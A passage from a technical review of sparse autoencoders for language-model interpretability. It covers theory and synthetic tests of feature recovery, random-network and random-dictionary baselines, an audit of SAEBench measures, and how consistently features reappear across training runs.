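- Any two features rarely occur together. Among the examples that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

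Language is unlikely to meet the last condition. With a million features, 1/√n is 0.001, so the condition requires every other feature to appear on fewer than one in a thousand of a feature's tokens. But a feature for "starts with S" would appear on every token that activates a feature for "short".

The theorem's conditions make recovery possible in principle, though data that break them might still have a single solution. But when Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders on 256 synthetic features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the theorem's limit of 1/√n, which was 1/16 in this case.

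### Features that shrink or vanish

A sparse autoencoder can learn the right direction for every feature and still give wrong values for how strongly the features are active. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for a simplified autoencoder that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with no offsets and no L1 penalty. In their setup, the features are independent and equally frequent, and those that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The true feature directions then minimise the loss, but the latent values are wrong whenever overlapping features are active together.

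In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features share two dimensions. The first feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. If the features' strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The latents are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature has a smaller latent than the weakest one. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking, and it happens without any L1 penalty.

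In another example, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each reading is the feature's own strength minus half the sum of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After the ReLU, only the first feature has a nonzero reading.

The encoder explains only part of the error. In the first example, true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation, so no method could recover the originals from it. In the second, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would fit the activation perfectly, so a stronger encoder that searched for the best fit could have found two of the three features, in the right order.

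Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear when features are so rare that two are almost never active together. In that limit, the autoencoder recovers every feature exactly, and the solution is unique if there are as many latents as features. A language model with dozens of active features per token is far from this limit. For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in the squared error to dimensions that mix more features, and they report that this makes the latents more interpretable. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the idealised model limits how far the analysis applies to real activations.

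### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The theory covers simplified autoencoders, so Korznikov and colleagues tested four standard designs on synthetic data. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, with about 20 active in each example, independently of one another. They set the autoencoders to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

In one version of the data, all features were equally frequent. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million examples to 6 in 100, which is closer to the long tail seen in practice. The paper's revised version gives these results:

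| Feature frequencies | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.9% | Almost none | About 0.67 for the three that failed |
| Unequal | 43% | 7–9% | About 0.71 for all four |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8, although it differs from TopK only in letting the number of active latents vary between examples. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit makes training less likely to find other solutions, but they don't test this. The paper's first version emphasized a recovery rate of 9%, which obscured TopK's near-complete success with equally frequent features.

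With unequal frequencies, the autoencoders mainly found the most common features. This is partly why explained variance can be high when recovery is low. The most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. If the recovered features are the most frequent ones, TopK could miss more than half the features and still rarely miss one that is active. The missed features would still matter to anyone looking for a rare concept.

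The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, but its 7–9% recovery rate is not an estimate for language models, because the features in its data interfere unusually strongly. With 20 active features of strength one in 100 dimensions, the interference is about √(20/100), or 0.45, more than twice the 0.21 calculated earlier for 100 active features in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because features in real networks are correlated. Correlation may have that effect, but a more realistic test would probably also have less interference.

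### Giving latents a target frequency

If training neglects rare features, some latents can be reserved for them. Chen and colleagues' method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target firing rate, for example ten groups with rates from 10% down to 0.1%. During training, it adjusts each latent's offset to keep its firing rate close to the target. A feature then tends to be learned by a latent whose target rate is somewhat above the feature's own frequency.

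Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 features. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, the method recovered all of them when the groups covered the features' actual frequencies and 3.9% when they didn't. TopK was also sensitive to the number of active latents, recovering 98.4% of the features with 20 and 23.4% with 50.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method, with a single group, recovers every feature if the features are about equally frequent and the dictionary is very large. If three equally strong features are active at a time and the target rate is 1%, the bound is roughly 100³, or a million, latents per feature. In their simulations, three latents per feature were enough. The bound is much higher because the proof treats each latent as learning alone. In practice, once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction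 error, so the other latents are less likely to learn it.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK. But nobody knows how often that model's features occur, so it is unclear whether the target rates covered the actual frequencies.

### Allowing too few latents to fire

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the wrong L0, the average number of latents active per input, can change what the latents represent. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice, assuming that a lower value only makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

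The smallest example has five perpendicular features, with two active on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five perfectly. A second autoencoder started at this correct solution, but with L0 lowered to 1.8, training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, those latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. By the same logic, a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

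In a larger example with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average, training produces an incorrect dictionary because it gives a lower error. An autoencoder that has the correct dictionary but can use only 5 latents per example (an L0 of 5) leaves out the other active features. A latent that blends features can partly reconstruct the missing ones, because they tend to occur with the features that do get a latent. At this L0, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will move away from it.

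Papers commonly compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. A method that always found the true features would lose this comparison at low L0.

Setting L0 too high also caused errors. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training led to the right features, but starting too low and raising it did not fully correct the errors.

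On a real model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least, since latents that share pieces of the same features will have more similar directions. In the toy data, the overlap was lowest at the true value of 11. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which sparse probes, classifiers limited to a few latents, performed best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most sparse autoencoders in use have too low an L0. However, Smith and colleagues found that the latents active on ordinary text became less interpretable as L0 rose, so the L0 that makes latents easiest to interpret may not be the one that makes them most accurate.

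### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Blending can also occur because the dictionary has too few latents in total. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1, a parent and a child. The parent occurs alone in 20% of examples and with the child in 5%. The child never occurs alone. Ideally, the latent would represent the parent and ignore the child.

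A direct calculation shows that this isn't what the squared error favours. Suppose the same direction, with length one, does both the encoding and the decoding:

| Latent's direction | Error with parent only | Error with both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Parent plus 0.24 of the child | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.038 |

The blended latent is slightly wrong on every example with the parent alone, but it reduces the error by almost half when both features are present. In the experiment, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this blending, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the blended latent fires no more often than a pure one. If the two features are only loosely correlated, a strong enough penalty can prevent it.

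Hedging is easy to confuse with absorption, but a larger dictionary reduces hedging and makes absorption worse. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error when a feature has no latent of its own. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the first few thousand latents act as a narrow dictionary.

The researchers measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents took over, their decoder directions should move as they lose those parts. Absorption would change the old latents' encoder instead. The old decoder directions moved more along the new ones than along random directions. The effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It was much smaller at 65,536, the largest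 size tested, but never reached zero.

### A larger synthetic benchmark

The experiments on L0 and hedging each isolate one problem. *SynthSAEBench* combines several in one dataset, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active in each example. The most common features occur in up to 40% of examples and the rarest in about 0.05%. Many features are correlated, and 10,880 of them belong to trees in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for language models.

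Matryoshka autoencoders did best of the designs tested, with an average F1 score of about 0.88 for how well each latent detects its closest feature. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features with a weighted sum, but the autoencoders don't extract all of it.

The benchmark's F1 of 0.88 isn't directly comparable to the 7–9% recovery rate reported by Korznikov and colleagues. The F1 score is an average over latents, so it leaves out the 12,288 or more features that have no latent, while the recovery rate counts every feature. Features also interfere less in the benchmark's data, where interference is about √(34/768), or 0.21, times the strength of a typical feature.

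Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but poor F1 scores. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as its latents got worse. Matching Pursuit was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

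This limits the argument for a stronger encoder in the example with three overlapping features. When the true directions are already known, a careful search finds better feature strengths. When the directions are still being learned, the stronger encoder's flexibility lets training reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions.

### Matching directions that never fire

A cosine above the threshold shows only that a latent's decoder direction is right; the encoder may still fail to make the latent fire. Bal (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026) tested this on a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders on the network's activations, a good one with 4 active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the closest direction and presented the feature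 alone 500 times.

In the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 closest latents never fired, so removing them had no effect. The abstract describes these 17 as up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but according to the body of the paper, only one of them passed. The relevant figures come from a second run, in which 3 of 18 matches above the threshold (17%) never fired in the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 (9%) never fired in the good one.

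All five cases have the same cause. The toy network had stored some features in opposite pairs, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for each pair. That latent fires for one feature and stays at zero for the other. Bal's score ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counted the latent as a nearly perfect match for both, with values as high as 0.9998. Keeping the sign would have revealed the problem. Forcing the latents to negative values, which the encoder never produces, did strongly increase the output for the missing feature.

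Bal also tried the test on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and example prompts for each. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired, but 7 concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

### How much synthetic data resembles a language model

The best evidence that *SynthSAEBench* is realistic is that it reproduces several patterns seen in real models. Linear probes beat latents, Matryoshka autoencoders have better latents than their reconstruction would suggest, and a higher L0 leads to more true detections but also more false alarms. But these patterns could have other causes in a language model. For instance, probes are trained on labels, so they might outperform latents whatever form the features take.

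Researchers also have to choose the number of features, their frequencies and their correlations without knowing the values in real models. According to the estimate published with the benchmark, its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows whether such a model has that many. The benchmark's feature directions are also nearly random. A trained model may instead arrange its features so that overlapping ones seldom occur together, which would make them easier to separate.

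The most basic assumption behind the synthetic data is that every feature is a fixed direction. *SynthSAEBench* treats this as a strength, arguing that an autoencoder design that fails even when the assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real model. The paper concludes that the problem lies in the autoencoders and their training rather than in the assumption. Its claim about the autoencoders is well supported, because they fail even on data made entirely of fixed directions. But such data can't show whether the assumption holds for language models, where both the autoencoders and the assumption could be at fault.

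Successes on data with known features are harder to extend to language models than failures are. Group Bias Adaptation recovers all the features if its target rates cover their frequencies, and the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies if features rarely occur together. Researchers could check either condition in a language model only if they already knew the model's features.

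## Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

On a real language model, researchers have to judge a dictionary by indirect scores, and a high score means little unless they know what a worthless dictionary would get. They can find out with a null test, which replaces part of the experiment with random numbers and repeats the same measurements. If a dictionary that can't have found the model's features scores 0.87 and a trained one scores 0.90, the 0.90 alone is no evidence that the trained one found them. Only the 0.03 difference can count as evidence, and only if it is larger than the noise in the test.

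Researchers have randomised the language model's weights to test whether a score depends on what the model learned. They have also randomised the autoencoder's directions to test whether the score depends on what the autoencoder learned.

### What the usual scores measure

Many of these comparisons use tests from *SAEBench*, which has eight measures. Three of them are loss recovered, absorption and an automated interpretability score based on the detection test. The other five are:

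| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier that uses only one, two or five latents can detect a labelled concept |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether setting a few latents to zero stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether setting one concept's latents to zero harms the classifier for that concept and spares the others |
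| Unlearning | Whether forcing latents to negative values removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |

The RAVEL test comes from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for comparing several kinds of interpretability methods. In the version for sparse autoencoders, the researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

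### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they kept the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, and replaced all other weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they replaced those matrices too. They also used the models from before training. As a lower baseline, they gave the trained model new random noise in place of each token's vector, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

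Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random latents from each autoencoder and used the labels to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to those for the noise control, which were about chance. Explained variance followed broadly the same pattern.

The paper also displays some randomly chosen latents from the largest model. For the ten from layers 0 to 16, the average score is 0.92 with trained weights, 0.83 with random weights but trained token vectors, and 0.51 with noise. This tiny sample favours the trained model, but the random model's score is still much closer to the trained model's score than to the noise score.

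Some of the labels that scored well are wrong. One latent from a random network fires on the word "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand". Its label describes body parts and objects held in the hand, yet scored 0.917. The label scored well because the test only measures whether it can be used to pick out the marked word.

Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and random networks differ in how widely their activity is spread over the vocabulary, a difference that average interpretability scores don't show. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one token or a handful, at every depth. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. For example, one at layer 20 responds to parts of famous people's names, such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", and had an interpretability score of 0.900.

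Why would a random network produce readable latents at all? Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the structure is already in the text. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

One explanation for why autoencoders find sparse features in a random network is that the network preserves sparse structure already in its input. It changes the features' directions, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. The other explanation is that a random network creates sparse structure of its own. In one paper's experiment, unstructured random vectors were passed through a small random MLP, and autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs with fewer active latents than they needed for the inputs. The paper leaves open which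 explanation matters more in transformers.

In either case, the autoencoder is detecting real patterns. A random transformer that gives "tasks" the same starting vector every time carries information about that word, and a latent that fires on "tasks" detects it correctly. The experiment shows that good labels for the latents don't establish that the model learned those concepts. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference has a more exact title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

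### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language models trained, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They compared ordinary training with three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random projections decide when each latent fires and only the decoder learns.
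- In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely and the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

Their headline results are 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL editing. These figures don't all belong to the same control. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, look less even:

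| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No control matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder reconstructs badly (with JumpReLU, it explains 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained autoencoder) and is much worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the spread of real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, it explained only 0.43 of the variance. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

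Korznikov and colleagues ran each version three times. Across both models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

The editing results at layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama are even less informative. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, since it fails to change the country but leaves the language alone. Every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at these layers, including a broken control on Llama that explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing. The models had probably already moved the facts about the city to other tokens by these layers, so no dictionary could have edited them well.

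### How much a nearly random direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive control, and the idea for it came from an ordinary training run. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86, but most directions had barely moved from their random starts. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that autoencoders do well by making tiny adjustments to random directions, without finding the model's features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that in short training runs, reconstruction could look finished while dictionaries from separate runs were only about as similar as random ones. Longer training made them more alike.

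But a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and t a feature's direction. In 2,304 dimensions, the two are almost perpendicular, so the latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

This direction has length one, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and it satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6. A random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach about 0.09.

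Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 with a feature would also fail the thresholds used to count recovered features in synthetic data. But a latent can be useful for editing or reconstruction without pointing exactly at a feature. Several latents can also combine to match a feature more closely than each does alone. If four latents with different random starts each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same feature and fire equally, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with the feature.

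They also tried tighter limits. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular target, yet the editing score was still 0.68. They take this as a sign that the score hardly depends on learned directions, but keeping uniformly drawn directions completely fixed lowers it to 0.56. Allowing a small tilt therefore closes about three-quarters of the gap between fixed directions and full training, which more naturally suggests that the score depends largely on the small learned change in direction.

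Giving the decoder some freedom did not improve sparse probing, however. The score was 0.67 with the directions completely fixed and 0.64 at the tightest limit.

### Which half of the autoencoder a score depends on

Chanin (2026) explains why in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, took a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and made two damaged versions. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so every latent fired as before but contributed some other latent's direction. In the other, Chanin used a random encoder and decoder, with a threshold set to give the same L0 as the original.

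| Measure | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder doesn't change them. A frozen encoder is a proper null test for these scores, but a frozen decoder isn't, because it leaves the encoder free to learn. The frozen encoder did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder on both. For editing, the directions matter, so the frozen decoder is the more relevant control, and it also did much worse than the trained autoencoder.

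The fully random version scores well below the trained one on every measure, so the scores do reflect learning. But on probing and interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5, the fully random autoencoder still gets 0.744 and 0.694. One reason is that probing picks the most useful latents out of thousands, and some random latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The trained autoencoder's interpretability score of 0.790 is 0.29 above guessing but only about 0.10 above the random autoencoder's score.

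This supports a conclusion about measurement, which Korznikov and colleagues eventually reached. In their February 2026 abstract, they concluded that current sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They wrote instead in their ICML abstract that current measures can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. In the revised paper, they call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

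### Auditing the benchmark

A gap between trained and random results is useful only if the measure is consistent enough to detect it and increases as the dictionary improves. Chanin checked six of the measures in *SAEBench*, including a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes.

Chanin measured noise by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for sae-probes, but 39% for targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting of removing ten latents. For the original sparse probing with one latent, Chanin calculates that two single runs should differ by at least 0.035 before anyone relies on the difference. The headline gap of 0.72 against 0.69 is smaller than that.

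Chanin also scored autoencoders repeatedly during training, when scores on a good measure should generally rise. Scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell over training when the tests removed 500 latents. Spurious correlation removal scores also fell at the usual setting of ten latents for two of the four autoencoders in the main comparison.

For the remaining check, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. Sparse probing scores tended to be higher when the learned directions were closer to the true ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with this closeness at the test's usual setting. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more latents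 removed, better dictionaries tended to score lower on this test.

Chanin therefore recommends that researchers stop using these two measures. Both adapt the method Marks and colleagues used to remove gender from a profession classifier, but the audit concerns the measures' use as general scores and doesn't undermine that earlier result.

The most reliable measure was sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier by testing it on held-out data. It separated very different autoencoders well, but was worse at separating four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of nested levels, which is closer to the comparisons researchers usually make when they improve a design. On several other measures, including the original sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs, so results from one run of each variant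 could easily be due to chance.

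## Whether repeated training finds the same features

Two training runs of the same design can produce different latents as well as different scores. Researchers can therefore also test a dictionary by comparing it with others, without knowing the true features. If a dictionary lists the units a network uses, a second run should produce the same list, and a larger dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one. If the lists disagree, at least one is incomplete or wrong, but agreement doesn't prove them correct, because every run may have made the same mistake.

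### Matching latents between runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers first have to pair up the latents from two runs, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions. They could pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other run, but then two latents might get the same partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. Suppose dictionaries A and B have two latents each, with these cosine similarities:

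| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| A2 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Latents A1 and A2 are both closest to B1, but one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with it. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 0.91. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.82 + 0.87 = 1.69, so the matching uses this pairing.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two TopK autoencoders whose training differed only in the random seed that set the starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By chance, the best match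 among 32,768 random directions in that space would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Overlap fell as the number of latents grew and as more of them could be active at once, but it rose with longer training.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to read. One had a label about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its assigned partner in the other run had a label about characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two latents was about 0.10. A single run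 can therefore miss readable latents that another run finds.

The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Agreement between them may therefore make the method look more consistent than it is.

### Why estimates of agreement differ

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched decoder directions. They had chosen the training settings that gave the most consistent results, so this is close to a best case. Latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged only 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents.

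Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if one of that run's latents had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

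| Study | Model and number of latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Share with the same partner and a cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to any latent | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average decoder cosine after matching | 0.80 |

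The results conflict less than they seem to. The lowest figures come from the largest dictionaries and the strictest matching rule, and an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches.

The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues got the best results from TopK and BatchTopK, while Paulo and Belrose got more overlap from ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. In the GPT-2 experiments, a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 62 had almost no unstable latents, but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK with 64 active latents. Latents that almost never fire may explain part of the disagreement, since they lowered the ReLU design's average consistency in Song and colleagues' study.

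Two training runs can learn similar directions but activate different latents on the same token. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M with 40 latents active per token. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either, or about 23 of each run's 40. Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to about 31 of 40 but made reconstruction slightly worse.

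### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Their strict test was the same as that of Paulo and Belrose. The looser one required only that the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner, however low the cosine. For Gemma 2 2B, they found:

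| Training tokens | BatchTopK, strict match | BatchTopK, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 66.6% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 80.2% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 83.5% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and very close at 25 million, long before the individual latents had settled.

Passing the looser test is weak evidence that two latents have the same meaning. In one pair that passed, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the 5-million-token latent was labeled as being about cancer and other medical topics, while the other was labeled as being about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs.

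In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues display, the features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely by chance and suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. If so, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less. 100% isn't a realistic target for the strict test, though, since even long runs on identical data don't fully match.

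### Different directions in the same space

The latents that fail to reappear differ systematically from those that do. In the GPT-2 experiments, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents. Labels for stable latents more often described phrases and broader meanings.

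To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of each to zero, always removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Unstable latents fire less often, so the unstable groups should have accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings. Even so, removing them barely affected reconstruction and raised GPT-2's prediction loss only modestly, while removing the smaller stable groups did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still matter for a rare concept.

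The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a similar part of the activation space in every run. A subspace fitted to one run's unstable directions captured those of a second run nearly as well as a subspace fitted to the second run's own directions. This part was smaller than the one containing the stable latents, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for stable latents.

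Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same data exactly without sharing any latents. Suppose one dictionary has three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point in the plane lies along one of these directions or between two neighbours, so the dictionary can reconstruct it exactly using at most two latents with positive values. A second dictionary with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of only 0.5, so no latent would count as shared.

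Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The general features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that placing features in a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove this causes every unstable latent in GPT-2.

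Reconstruction depends on whether the active directions can add up to the activation, and many sets of directions can do that. This would explain why reconstruction settles early and why much longer training doesn't make all latents stable. For GPT-2, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Agreement between runs depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, though their labels could still get high interpretability scores. Comparing runs therefore showed a difference between the trained and randomized models that the interpretability scores did not.

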